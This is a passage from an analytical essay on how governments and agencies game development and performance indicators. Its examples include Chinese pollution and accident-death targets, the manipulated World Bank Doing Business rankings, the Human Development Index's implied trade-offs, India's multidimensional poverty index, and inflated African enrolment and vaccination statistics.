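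The gap was also larger at automatic stations than at stations where technicians tested the water by hand. He and colleagues take this as a sign that officials had been manipulating the manual readings. If so, automation led them to clean up the water instead, though mainly upstream of the sensors.

Officials could also be selective about pollutants. Chen, Kahn and colleagues studied the Yangtze in *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China*. The authorities there concentrated on chemical oxygen demand (COD), so local officials had little incentive to reduce other, more harmful pollutants outside the target. Stricter rules in some parts of the river basin also pushed polluting industry towards the upper river, so its waste flowed past more people. Adding a second pollutant to the target would give officials a reason to reduce that pollutant, but not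 to stop industry from moving upstream.

### Clean air near the monitor

The same thing happened with air, though the effect was much smaller. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used satellite data to compare air near the automated monitors with air farther away, before and after each monitor started, which happened at different times in different cities. Automation reduced pollution near the monitors by 3.2 percent relative to areas farther away.

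Automation removed much of the false reporting. Its effect on air quality across whole cities, however, was small and statistically insignificant, according to a summary published by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2025). The benefit shrank steadily with distance from the monitor and approached zero at about 120 kilometres.

Ground monitors alone could not have shown this, because the cleaner air was concentrated around them. A satellite measures the whole city, including places where an official has no reason to clean the air.

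Officials can also concentrate their efforts on particular days. BIV, a Canadian business newspaper, reported on a study of 189 Chinese cities from December 2013 to March 2016. During the annual local political meetings, which last about five days, the air quality index was 4.8 percent lower (cleaner) than usual for the season. Pollution rebounded in the five days afterwards. Even if every reading was accurate, delegates who judged a city by its air that week would have thought it cleaner than it usually was.

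### Ceilings on accidental deaths

In 2004 the central government gave each province annual limits on accidental deaths, with separate limits for different kinds of accident. Exceeding a limit could damage an official's chances of promotion. In their 2017 article *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found that, in every category they examined, far more provinces reported death counts just below the limit than just above it.

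The pattern resembles the one in the blue-sky data, but stopping work at dangerous sites late in the year is a more plausible explanation here than closing factories was there. Officials in a province that has nearly reached its limit in November know exactly how many more deaths they can report. But deaths are too unpredictable for caution alone to produce such a sharp drop at the limit, which Fisman and Wang regard as a sign of manipulation.

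Fisman and Wang also found that reported deaths fell further in provinces that gave city officials similar safety incentives. This could be because cities prevented more accidents or because more officials had a reason to hide them. Each year's deaths helped determine the next year's ceiling, so provinces may have had a reason to report extra deaths to get a looser limit. Fisman and Wang found no evidence that any did so.

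Road deaths offer a partly independent check, because health workers register deaths separately from the police. Guoqing Hu, Timothy Baker and Susan Baker compared the two sources in a 2011 article in the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization*. Between 2002 and 2007, the death rate in the police figures fell by more than a quarter, while the rate in the health registrations rose slightly. The registrations came from a sample of places, and the fall in the police figures may have begun before the ceilings. Even so, the comparison gives little evidence that the ceilings made roads much safer in their first few years.

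### Did officials give up growth for cleaner air and water?

The cost of water regulation to firms is good evidence that officials were no longer pursuing growth alone. He and colleagues estimate that reducing industrial COD between 2000 and 2007 cost more than 800 billion yuan in lost industrial output. The total is uncertain because it extrapolates from firms near the stations to the whole country. But a leader who cared only about growth would not have made productive factories spend heavily on treatment plants, even along a few kilometres of river.

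Industrial COD emissions fell by 27.6 percent over the same years. The average grade at the monitoring stations also improved by more than 0.6 on a six-point scale between 2002 and 2007, but officials had a reason to influence those readings. The firm-level emissions data are more trustworthy because the law forbids officials to use them to punish polluters, so firms had little to gain from lying.

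The best evidence on air quality comes from satellites. In 2013 the central government set targets for PM2.5, the finest and most harmful particles, including a cut of 25 percent by 2017 in the region around Beijing. According to the University of Chicago's Air Quality Life Index, which uses satellite data, China's PM2.5 pollution fell by more than 40 percent between 2013 and 2021. Researchers calibrate the satellite estimates partly against ground monitors, so the two sources aren't fully independent, but stuffing cotton into the intakes of a few monitors couldn't produce a fall of that size across the country.

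The satellite data can't show how much of the improvement the scorecards caused. The government also tightened emission rules for power stations and replaced coal heating in many homes, and local officials had to carry out many of these measures. The targets probably helped, but there is no similar country without them to compare with China.

The US embassy in Beijing began publishing its own PM2.5 readings in 2008, when China's official index still left out PM2.5. This independent source disappeared in March 2025, when the US State Department stopped sharing air data from its embassies and consulates.

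### Cutting the number of targets

False reporting predated the new targets. In January 2017 the governor of Liaoning province admitted that local governments there had inflated their fiscal revenue from 2011 to 2014. Officials elsewhere coached residents on how to answer surveys about local prosperity. In 2019 the National Bureau of Statistics took over calculating provincial output, so provinces no longer produced the growth figures their superiors used to judge them.

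The Party has also tried to simplify the scorecards. In December 2013 its personnel department told superiors not to rank local leaders by economic growth alone. By then many departments had obtained their own targets, and some had obtained vetoes. In October 2018 the Party's General Office ordered cuts to inspections and assessments and criticized the overuse of vetoes and signed pledges to meet targets. In August 2024 the Party issued new rules to reduce local officials' burden of paperwork and assessments, which suggests that the earlier order had not solved the problem.

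Fewer targets would leave officials more time for work that nobody scores, but the remaining figures would be no harder to falsify. The government addressed falsification separately when it revised the Statistics Law in September 2024. The revised law requires government bodies to assign responsibility for preventing and punishing false data. In many places, however, local officials still collect the figures their superiors use to judge them.

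## The World Bank's Doing Business index

The World Bank's Doing Business index, published from 2003 to 2019, measured business regulation, not wellbeing. But it was a composite indicator, like the Human Development Index, and investigators have documented its problems in unusual detail. Governments worked to raise their rank, much as Soviet factories and Chinese cities did with their figures, and the people who calculated the index also altered it.

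### How the ranking worked

The World Bank's *Doing Business 2020*, the last edition, covered 12 areas of regulation in 190 economies. Ten of these areas counted towards the ranking, including starting a business, getting construction permits, paying taxes and enforcing contracts. The Bank's internal auditors count 41 indicators under the ten areas, based on about 490,000 data points each year (World Bank, *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report*, 2020).

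To compare countries, staff asked lawyers, accountants and other experts about a standard hypothetical case. For starting a business, the case was a domestically owned company of modest size in the country's largest business city. The experts estimated how many procedures its founders would have to complete, how many days these would take and what they would cost. Staff also used laws, information from governments and advice from the Bank's regional offices, according to *The Doing Business Report (DBR)*. Later editions combined data from two cities for the most populous countries, such as China, India and Russia.

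Staff rescaled the results to run from 0 to 100 and took a simple average of the ten topics, so quick electricity connections could make up for slow courts. The index left out corruption, crime and political stability.

### How governments climbed

In May 2012, Vladimir Putin ordered his government to raise Russia from 120th place in the index to 50th by 2015 and 20th by 2018. A state agency drew up "road maps" for separate groups of procedures. Russia, which had once ranked last of 183 economies for getting an electricity connection, ranked 7th on that topic and 28th overall in the 2020 edition. Small firms in Moscow probably did get connected faster, but Russia's higher ranking is not evidence that its courts had become more independent or its officials less corrupt.

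Other governments also organized themselves around the index. Colombia and Rwanda set up reform committees that reported to their presidents. A commentary from Griffith University calls the efforts of several Asian countries a misguided "scramble to win the rankings game", which the Bank did little to stop.

India rose 79 places in five years, to 63rd, according to Swarajya's *World Bank Revises Down China's Ease of Doing Business 2018 Ranking*. Its rank for construction permits went from 181st to 27th in two editions, after Delhi and Mumbai simplified their procedures. Those were the only two Indian cities in the data, so India's rank would have been the same even if builders in Chennai had gained nothing.

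Governments could also tailor reforms to the type of project in the hypothetical case. The construction topic described a two-storey warehouse, so a city that sped up approvals only for small warehouses would improve its country's score without helping anyone who wanted to build a factory. Nobody has worked out how much of the world's apparent progress came from reforms this narrow.

A cruder method was to tell the local experts who contributed to the index how to answer. In 2021, Bank staff told an outside panel reviewing the index that some governments had done this.

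Defenders of the index could point to many real changes in law. The Bank counted 294 reforms in 115 economies in the year to May 2019. In *The Power of Ranking* (2019), the political scientists Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons concluded that governments responded to being ranked publicly, sometimes with reforms they explicitly linked to the index. Some reforms mattered well beyond the cities the index measured, such as India's 2016 bankruptcy law, which applied nationwide.

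There is also evidence that this kind of reform can help. The economist Miriam Bruhn found that when Mexican municipalities simplified business registration, the number of registered businesses rose by about 5 percent. That programme began before the first Doing Business report, so the index didn't prompt it, but the finding makes the defenders' case more plausible.

According to Mint's opinion piece *Ease of doing business* (2026), a company in India can now register and be ready to trade within a week, and state governments have made more than 9,700 reforms. The effort clearly extended beyond Delhi and Mumbai. But Indian courts have 50 million pending cases, a backlog that has grown by roughly 80 percent in a decade. Registration is much easier to speed up than a court system, and the index gave each topic the same weight.

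### What firms experienced

The World Bank's separate Enterprise Surveys ask managers about their own experience, so unlike a count of reforms, they can show whether firms noticed any difference. *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) compared the surveys with Doing Business on the time taken to get an operating licence, get a construction permit and import goods. The legally required times in Doing Business were a poor guide to the times that firms reported.

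An earlier study of Africa, *Deals versus Rules* (Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett, 2010), had found the same. It describes the index's indicators as "virtually uncorrelated" with what firms reported. The gap between law and practice was wider where the formal rules were more burdensome.

Their explanation is that where the state enforces rules weakly, strict regulations lead firms to make deals with officials. Suppose the law requires procedures that take 200 days. One firm knows an official and gets its permit in ten days, another pays a bribe and gets it in thirty, and a third follows the rules and waits. If the government cuts the legal time to 100 days, the country's score rises, but only the third firm is sure to gain.

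This comparison is not perfectly fair to the index. Some mismatch is inevitable because the surveys cover many kinds of firm in many places, while the index describes one hypothetical company. The survey answers may also leave out firms that gave up on a permit. The Bank was open about measuring the law, which is worth knowing in itself, but ministers and investors read the ranking as a measure of what doing business was actually like. Kar, Pritchett and colleagues point out in *Doing business in a deals world* that this reading assumes that firms actually get permits according to the rules and that officials actually carry out the required checks.

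### Seven places for China

The best evidence about the index's makers comes from *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), a report by the law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank hired in January 2021. The firm's lawyers reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees.

In 2017 the Bank was asking its member countries for more capital, and China's support mattered. Chinese officials had complained for months that China's 78th place did not reflect its reforms. In October the draft of the next edition put China 85th. The head of the research department explained that China had improved in absolute terms, but countries close to it in the ranking had improved more. On October 16 the team approved the report for printing with that rank.

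The next day, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, met the team's managers and asked how China's rank could be higher. One idea was to count Hong Kong, which ranked 5th on its own, as part of China. In a simulation, the two together ranked 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, took over the issue on October 18 and ruled out including Hong Kong for political reasons. A manager suggested using the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's scores instead of a weighted average of the two. This would not have helped, because the same rule would also have raised the scores of other countries with two cities in the data.

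The team then looked for individual data points to change instead of the rules. Simeon Djankov, a founder of the index and by then an adviser to Georgieva, worked on this with the managers. They wanted data that were open to some "reasonable question" and that they could change with the "least damage" to the rest of the report. They chose three data points, on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. For getting credit, they gave China more points for a law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, which made the change defensible. No other country had the same law, so no other score had to change.

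China's score rose from 64.5 to 65.3 out of 100, and it ranked 78th in the published report, the same as the year before. Without the increase, it would have ranked seven places lower.

### Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Azerbaijan

Two years later, the pressure was over the list of most improved countries. The draft for the 2020 edition put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Djankov, who now ran the department responsible for the index, told the team to find a way to move Jordan out of first place. An employee he sent to Jordan to check its reforms reported that the data were correct. The team then raised Saudi Arabia's score by adding a point for its treatment of debts and lowering the figure for the time firms needed to comply with a new value added tax. The United Arab Emirates had a similar tax system, so the team changed its figure as well.

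Machen and colleagues think the likely aim was to reward Saudi Arabia, which was paying the Bank for advice, including advice on reforms the index measured. Djankov had predicted in a speech there that the advice would improve the country's results.

Azerbaijan's score, by contrast, was lowered. Djankov suspected that its government had influenced the local experts. The team confirmed most of the reforms but left three of them uncounted on his orders. He also brought forward a new scoring method for the protection of minority investors after hearing that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. The new method affected many other countries, which had received no warning.

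The Bank published corrections in December 2020. The ranks below come from Swarajya, except Saudi Arabia's, which come from GKToday's *World Bank's updated Doing Business rankings*.

| Economy | Edition | What staff changed | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | Starting a business, getting credit, paying taxes | 78 | 85 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | Legal rights of lenders and borrowers, time to comply with value added tax | 62 | 63 |
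| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | Time to comply with value added tax | 16 | 16 |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | Three reforms left uncounted | 34 | 28 |

The data changes raised Saudi Arabia only one place in the ranking. But without them it would not have been the year's top improver, and Azerbaijan would have been among the top ten improvers, according to Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data*.

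### The replies

Kim confirmed that he had asked his staff where China was "coming out" in the ranking. He said they might have mistaken this for an instruction to improve China's position, but that they were unlikely to have acted on their own. The investigators found no proof that he had directly ordered anyone to make illegitimate changes.

Georgieva had become head of the International Monetary Fund by the time the findings came out. She denied asking Djankov to get involved, and in a statement quoted in Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* she said, "I disagree fundamentally with the findings and interpretations". In October 2021 the Fund's executive board said the information it had reviewed did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role, and kept her in the post.

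Djankov told the investigators that he had no role in revising the 2018 report and had been in London for most of the period. They didn't believe him, because entry records placed him in the Bank's Washington offices and he had answered the proposed changes to China's data with an email that began "Excellent work". He said he could not remember the email. He said the request on Saudi Arabia had come from two senior officials in the Bank's Middle East department, who denied it. He defended his treatment of Azerbaijan and said the new scoring method was more accurate, but conceded he may have introduced it too early.

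The investigators stressed that they were not accusing any government of misconduct. They had studied the Bank's staff and leaders, and governments often took a legitimate interest in their countries' rankings.

### Many places to adjust

Two ideas for raising China's ranking failed because they involved changing a rule, and the one that worked changed inputs instead. A new rule applies to every country, so other governments can see it and some will gain or lose by it. Each input applies to only one country, and an index with 490,000 inputs has many places where a small change will look like an ordinary judgement.

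A small change in one topic could move a country several places in the ranking. The "getting credit" topic had 20 points, 12 for legal rights and 8 for credit information. One extra point, such as the one Saudi Arabia received, therefore added 5 out of 100 to the topic score and 0.5 to the overall score. Near China's position in the ranking, a difference of 0.8 in the overall score was worth seven places, so one extra point for legal rights would have been worth about four places.

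The index's breadth limited what any one change could do. To recover seven places, the managers needed changes in three topics, whereas a change in one might have been enough if the index had covered only getting credit. But breadth also made the changes harder to spot. The World Bank's auditors found that staff had changed the data 112 times over three editions after circulating the draft within the Bank. Most of these changes had a documented reason, and the nine without an adequate one were the same nine that staff later reported as irregular.

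Three members of the team were supposed to review such cases in turn, and five of the nine irregular changes went through this review. The reviewers worked for the managers who wanted the changes, so adding a fourth from the same team would hardly have helped. Of 15 staff members the auditors interviewed, nine said they had been pressured to manipulate data, and eight of those said they had done it.

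In June 2020, after Djankov had left, the same eight employees reported the changes, which no outside test had exposed. Because the pressure came from the top, the measure's independence depended on junior staff, some of whom feared that the Bank would not renew their contracts.

### B-READY

In 2013 an independent panel advised the Bank to drop the overall ranking, but the Bank refused, according to Devex's *Data concerns reopen debate over World Bank Doing Business rankings*. The Bank suspended the index in August 2020 and cancelled it on September 16, 2021, the same day it released WilmerHale's findings.

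A replacement, Business Ready (B-READY), appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It still has ten topics, but it scores each one separately on the quality of regulations, on public services and on how efficiently things work in practice. In the first edition, Hungary led on regulations, Estonia on public services and Singapore on efficiency, according to Lawder's *World Bank launches new business climate survey*. Nearly all 50 economies did better on regulations than on public services, according to MyJoyOnline's *Implementation gaps hinder business climate in 50 economies*. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett's work would lead one to expect this gap.

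The biggest change is that firms now supply part of the data. The 2025 edition used about 58,000 surveys and nearly 5,000 local experts, according to The New Times' *Rwanda takes top spot in Africa's 2025 business rankings*. It is much harder for a manager at the Bank to reconsider the average answer of several hundred firms than one expert's reading of a law. A government that changes a law without changing practice should also gain less.

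But firm surveys are no longer an independent check on a score once they count towards it. Governments also now have a reason to coach the firms, as some Chinese officials coached residents.

B-READY also has about 1,200 indicators per economy, so there are more inputs to adjust than before. The Bank's protection against this is mainly procedural. When Djankov changed the scoring method late in 2019, his staff believed the change broke the rules but could not point to a written one. The Bank now publishes a manual of protocols and safeguards, listed in the World Bank's *Business Enabling Environment*, and data from which outsiders can recalculate the scores. Recalculation would expose a change to the formula, but not a biased judgement staff made before the data came out.

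The World Bank's *Business Ready 2025* was an interim edition covering 101 economies. According to the report, the Bank planned to complete the rollout with a fuller edition in 2026, which Mint expected that September. Governments have kept looking for a single rank. In January 2026, the head of the Philippine agency for cutting red tape welcomed his country's ranking of 53rd out of 101, according to The Manila Times' *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report* (2026).

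## Human development and multidimensional poverty indexes

In *Mashup Indices of Development*, Ravallion (2011) recalls a conversation he had, as head of research at the World Bank, with a cabinet minister from a developing country. The minister's president had ordered him to do something quickly about the country's low Doing Business rank. The minister passed a few simple laws and the rank rose markedly, but he readily admitted that the country's development would probably not benefit.

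The Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990, scores countries on life expectancy, education and income. All three usually change slowly, so a government has few ways to raise its score quickly except by manipulating the data. Newer poverty indexes, by contrast, count the hardships of individual households, so a small, cheap change can take a family out of official poverty.

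### Fifty cents for a year of life

For its first twenty years the HDI was the arithmetic mean of three scores between 0 and 1. In 2010 the UNDP changed to a geometric mean, so that a high income could no longer fully make up for short lives or poor schooling. It also revised the education measures and the end points of each scale. The index uses the logarithm of income, so an extra hundred dollars counts for more in a poor country than in a rich one.

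Any such formula implies an exchange rate between income and length of life. Ravallion's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011) defines this rate as the extra income per person that would offset the loss of one year of life expectancy. Under the new formula, it was $0.51 a year in Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the index, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest value was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although average income differed by a factor of only 460.

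The 2010 end points show where the fifty-one cents came from. The lowest income on the scale was $163 per person, which was Zimbabwe's own income in 2008, and the lowest life expectancy was 20 years. If y is income per person and L is life expectancy, the value of a year is

y × ln(y / 163) / (L − 20)

In the 2010 report, Zimbabwe had an income of about $176 per person and a life expectancy of about 47 years. At those levels, one more year of life expectancy would have raised the HDI only as much as roughly $0.50 of extra income per person. This is because the HDI is a geometric mean, which depends on proportional changes in its component scores. Zimbabwe's income was so close to the bottom of the scale that its income score was only about 0.01, and one more dollar per person would have raised that score by about 7 percent. One more year of life expectancy would have raised the health score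 by about 4 percent.

With an arithmetic mean and the same end points, the year would have been worth about $18. With the geometric mean but a minimum income of $100 instead of $163, it would have been worth about $3.70. The UNDP has used the $100 minimum since 2011. The people who chose the minimum probably didn't think of it as a decision about the value of life in Zimbabwe.

A geometric mean rewards gains in the weakest dimension most. In the poorest countries that dimension was income, so switching to it raised the reward for higher income and lowered the reward for longer lives. Ravallion calculates that Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of more than 150 years to reach the HDI of the next country up, the Democratic Republic of Congo. Segura and Moya, two critics of the HDI, proposed a stricter rule in 2009, under which a country's score would be its lowest component. That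 rule would not have helped, because an extra year of life in Zimbabwe would have added nothing to its score.

Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, finds that the index's new formula values an extra year of schooling at many times what that year adds to people's earnings.

### "Mashup" indexes and their defenders

Ravallion calls the HDI a "mashup" index, meaning a composite whose makers are free to choose its components and weights because theory offers little guidance. Gross domestic product is also a composite, but it uses market prices as weights, and economists have debated for decades when those prices are misleading. The HDI has weighted its three dimensions equally since 1990, which Ravallion finds hard to explain unless the UNDP happened to choose the right weights at the start.

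Index designers often defend their weights by showing that other weights produce nearly the same ranking. Ravallion built an alternative HDI that put a more plausible value on life, and its correlation with the official one was 0.98. Yet New Zealand fell from 3rd to 18th and Qatar rose from 38th to 3rd, so a high overall correlation offers little reassurance to officials who answer for their country's rank.

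Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi, from the team behind the 2010 report, replied that the HDI is not a complete measure of welfare and that no government aims only to maximize it, so the implied exchange rates are not "values" in any meaningful sense. They also attributed the low figures for poor countries to the sensible assumption that extra income matters less as people get richer. According to Ravallion's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Rodríguez went further in a blog debate and called it "incorrect" to calculate the exchange rates at all.

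Ravallion answers that an exchange rate is a property of the formula, however the result is used. He also points out that Rodríguez had criticized the old HDI for its constant exchange rates, which is hard to reconcile with thinking they're irrelevant. Finally, he shows that the multiplication also lowers the weight on life expectancy, so the treatment of income can't be the whole explanation.

Ravallion has the stronger argument about measurement, but the defenders have a point about incentives, because a bad exchange rate distorts policy only if somebody acts on it. The UNDP has claimed that its reports influence governments. The economist T. N. Srinivasan wrote in 1994 that there was no evidence of this. Ravallion thinks countries learn from each other more than Srinivasan allowed, but doubts that the HDI has much to do with it. If they are right, the HDI may have escaped serious gaming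 mainly because so little depended on it, which is the reason Campbell gave for the census escaping it.

### Errors in the data and the classes

Some drug discounts and aid did depend on the HDI's three classes, however. Until 2010 the UNDP labelled a country's development low below 0.5, medium from 0.5 to 0.8, and high above that. Wolff, Chong and Auffhammer (2010), in *Classification, Detection and Consequences of Data Error*, report that the drug company Merck offered discounts of up to 90 percent to "low" countries and 75 percent to "medium" ones, and that the Irish government directed its aid particularly towards the "low" group. A health minister could therefore have preferred a score of 0.49 to one of 0.51, even if the president wanted a higher ranking.

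Wolff and colleagues studied 99 countries from 1990 to 2006 and separated three reasons why a country might be in the wrong class:

| Source of error | What happened | Countries in the wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| Data revisions | Agencies later corrected the figures for health, education or income | 11% |
| Changes of formula | The UNDP revised its method, and the same data gave a different score | 21% |
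| Unadjusted boundaries | The UNDP kept 0.5 and 0.8 although the new formulas had shifted the scores | 34% |

The first two percentages are expected values from a statistical model, while the third comes from a simple comparison. In 1990 Morocco scored 0.49 and Egypt 0.50, which put them on either side of the lower boundary. The formula in use from 1999 would have given them 0.54 and 0.56 on the same year's data, so Wolff and colleagues moved the boundary to 0.55. By the same reasoning, they moved the upper one from 0.80 to 0.70. This procedure assumes that the original boundaries were meaningful, which is debatable, but it shows how much the labels depended on the UNDP's revisions.

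A country's plausible rank also differed from its published one by nine places on average. Yet combining the three dimensions made the result more accurate, because the errors in health, education and income were almost unrelated, so an overestimate in one often cancelled an underestimate in another. The average of three unrelated errors of equal size is typically only about 58 percent as large as each one. A composite has this advantage when the errors are honest mistakes, but not when an official inflates all three figures, because the errors then run in the same direction.

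In 1990 countries' scores were spread fairly evenly from 0 to 1, but by 2006 there were two sharp peaks, at about 0.5 and 0.8, exactly where the class boundaries were. The distribution changed shape when the UNDP changed the formula, which no government controlled, so the peaks are weaker evidence of manipulation than the cluster beside the limit in Chinese air data. The Royal Economic Society's *The Questionable Reliability Of International Statistics* (2011), a press briefing on the study, says only that the classes "might potentially" encourage countries to manipulate their data, and names none that did.

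The UNDP replied that its 2010 revision had made the method and the classes robust. That year it divided countries into four equal groups, so a country could change class because others had improved. In 2014 it returned to fixed boundaries. The two lowest, 0.55 and 0.70, are the same as those Wolff and colleagues had calculated for the old index.

### Counting a household's deprivations

Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed a method that scores each household before adding up the results, so unlike national averages, it can show whether the people who lack schooling are the same people who lack clean water. Bhutan's happiness index uses a version of it, and so does the global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI), which Alkire and Maria Emma Santos designed for the UNDP's 2010 report.

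The method uses two kinds of cutoff. The first determines whether a household is deprived on each indicator, such as access to electricity. Each indicator has a weight, the weights add up to 1, and a household's score is the sum of the weights of the indicators on which it is deprived. The second cutoff is the minimum score at which a household counts as poor. It was 30 percent in the first global MPI and is now usually one third.

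India's national index, which the government's policy institute NITI Aayog first published in 2021, has twelve indicators. They include the global ten, plus maternal health and bank accounts:

| Dimension | Indicators and weights |
|---|---|
| Health | Nutrition 1/6; child and adolescent mortality 1/12; maternal health 1/12 |
| Education | Years of schooling 1/6; school attendance 1/6 |
| Living standards | Cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water, electricity, housing, assets and bank account, 1/21 each |

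In a hypothetical household, nobody has finished six years of school. The family cooks with wood, lives in a mud-floored house and has neither a toilet nor a bank account. Its score is 1/6 + 4/21 = 0.357, which is above one third, so all its members count as poor. If one of them opens an account and puts nothing in it, the score falls to 1/6 + 3/21 = 0.310 and the family no longer counts as poor, even though its schooling, fuel, housing and sanitation are unchanged.

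An account has some value, since the government pays many benefits into accounts. But the threshold effect applies to households too, so an official who wanted to reduce poverty on paper would look for families with deprivation scores just above one third and for whichever deprivation was cheapest to remove.

The method's designers partly anticipated the problem. The MPI is the share of people who are poor multiplied by the average score among the poor, so it falls when a very poor family loses one deprivation but stays poor. The partial credit is small, however. Suppose a second family has the same deprivations as the first and is also malnourished, for a score of 0.524. Opening an account lowers its score by only 0.048. Opening one for the first family removes its entire 0.357 from the index, because the index ignores the remaining deprivations of anyone who isn't poor, and so lowers the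 MPI seven and a half times as much.

Ravallion objects to the trade-offs between components here too. In the global index, preventing a child's death counts as much as replacing a family's dirt floor, ending its use of wood for cooking, and remedying its lack of a radio, television, telephone, bicycle or car. In the Indian index, malnutrition has three and a half times the weight of lacking a bank account. He would rather look at each deprivation separately, since a government that wants to fix one has to go back to the components anyway. The counterargument is that separate totals would not show whether the deprivations fall on the same people, which is the information the method adds.

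### Bank accounts and toilets in India

India provides a partial test of whether officials exploit easily manipulated indicators. In August 2014 the government began a campaign to give every household a bank account, and critics soon complained that most of the new accounts were empty. In September 2016 *The Indian Express* reported that about ten million of them held one rupee. Bank employees told the newspaper they had made such deposits themselves, under pressure to reduce the number of zero-balance accounts.

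If the employees' reports are accurate, the one-rupee deposits were a way of gaming the number of empty accounts rather than the MPI. The MPI treats an empty bank account the same as a full one, so a one-rupee deposit has no effect on it. The campaign also began seven years before NITI Aayog published the index, so the index can't have been the motive.

Empty accounts may still have made poverty appear to fall faster than it did. Between the national surveys of 2015–16 and 2019–21, the share of Indians who were poor on this index fell from about 25 to 15 percent. Over the same period, the share in households without an account fell from about 10 to 4 percent. Even if an account alone had been enough to stop each of those people being counted as poor, accounts would explain only about six of the ten percentage points. Their true contribution was probably much smaller, because many people without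 accounts either were not poor to begin with or would still have been poor with one.

The official claim about toilets was more clearly false. In October 2019 the prime minister, Narendra Modi, declared rural India free of open defecation, after local officials had certified one village after another. In the National Family Health Survey of 2019–21, about 26 percent of rural households still used no toilet. Some of the interviews took place before the declaration, but a campaign that had reached every village could hardly have left out a quarter of households. The figure had fallen greatly, from 54 percent in 2015–16, so officials were exaggerating a real improvement, as happened with waiting times in English emergency departments.

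The certificates did not affect the MPI, because its data come from the same household survey. Interviewers ask what kind of toilet members of the household usually use, so even a newly built toilet should not count if the family stores firewood in it. For bank accounts, they ask only whether anyone has one. An indicator that records use is harder to game than one that records possession, and India's index contains both kinds. Opening accounts that nobody uses would be an obvious way to game the index, but there is no proven case of anyone doing so for that purpose.

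### Where money followed the numbers

The evidence of gaming is stronger in Africa, where governments and donors attached money directly to reported figures. Sandefur and Glassman (2014), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, compared official statistics with household surveys and described errors in the official figures that arose when governments misled foreign donors and when schools misled their own governments.

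When governments abolished primary school fees and instead paid schools a grant for each pupil, they gave head teachers a financial reason they had not had before to invent pupils. Official enrolment exceeded the survey figure by 2.4 percentage points on average before the change, and the gap grew by roughly 10 points afterwards, according to the Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*. In Kenya, the ministry's figures showed substantial growth in enrolment, while surveys showed little or none. Official figures for Tanzania suggested that nearly every child was in school, but surveys found that one in six children aged 7 to 13 was not.

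Some of the gap may arise innocently, because children may register and then stop attending, or register at two schools. But unregistered private schools often don't report their pupils, which lowers official figures. The Center for Global Development's *Delivering on the Data Revolution in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2014) reports that official enrolment was slightly lower than survey enrolment in 15 countries outside Africa. The timing is the most persuasive part of the evidence, because there was no reason for ordinary errors to grow when the grants arrived.

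False enrolment figures could also raise a country's HDI even if nobody meant to influence the index, since the UNDP took its education data from UNESCO, which relied largely on education ministries. In this case the breadth of the index would have limited the effect, because before 2010 enrolment made up a third of the education score and so a ninth of the HDI. Overstating the overall enrolment rate by 10 percentage points would have added about 0.011 to the HDI, less than half the typical error from data revisions.

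Vaccination provides an example of governments misleading donors. From 2000 Gavi, an international alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, offered governments $20 for each additional child who received all three doses of the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine (DTP3), and relied on the governments' own counts. An earlier study of 193 countries had compared those counts with household surveys. The Center for Global Development warned readers not to treat the study as a case against paying for results in general.

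Sandefur and Glassman compared DTP3 with measles vaccine, which clinics reported through the same system but which did not affect Gavi's reward. After 2000, official DTP3 coverage rose relative to the surveys, while the gap for measles stayed about the same. Generally weak record-keeping should have affected both vaccines' figures. Sandefur and Glassman estimate that the reward inflated reported DTP3 coverage by about 5 percent across 41 African countries.

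A later study, *Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage* (Dolan and MacNeil, 2017), seems to contradict them. It matched 71 surveys with official figures for children born around 2009 to 2013. Official coverage was higher than survey coverage for every vaccine. The median gap was 27 percentage points for DTP3 and 26 to 30 for the others, so the DTP3 figures were no more inflated than those for vaccines that had never earned a reward.

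The two results can both be right. Sandefur and Glassman measured how the gap changed when the payments began, while Dolan and MacNeil compared its size across vaccines about a decade later. Dolan and MacNeil also counted a child as vaccinated only if the family could show a card, which must have made their gaps larger, since some families of vaccinated children had lost the card. Still, their figures are a reason not to attribute the whole gap to the payments. Even the *Data Revolution* report, which drew on Sandefur and Glassman's work, says that incentives may not explain most of the discrepancies. Clinics also count doses they have sent out but not given, and officials calculate coverage from population estimates that are years out of date.

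Payment can even reduce false reporting. IGC's *Time, incentives, and the integrity of frontline health data* describes public health workers who reported their own visits to households. About a tenth of the visits they reported on Mondays had never happened, rising to about two thirds on Saturdays, as the weekly deadline approached. A steady payment for each reported visit reduced the number of invented ones, and extra rewards early in the week led to more real visits. The workers had been falsifying reports before anyone paid them by the visit, apparently because of pressure from the deadline alone.

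## National happiness and wellbeing indexes

The HDI and the MPI use facts such as people's schooling and housing to estimate how well they live. Some governments also ask people how they feel about their lives. Bhutan combines the answers with other survey data in a single index, while the United Kingdom shows them on a dashboard.

### Bhutan's index

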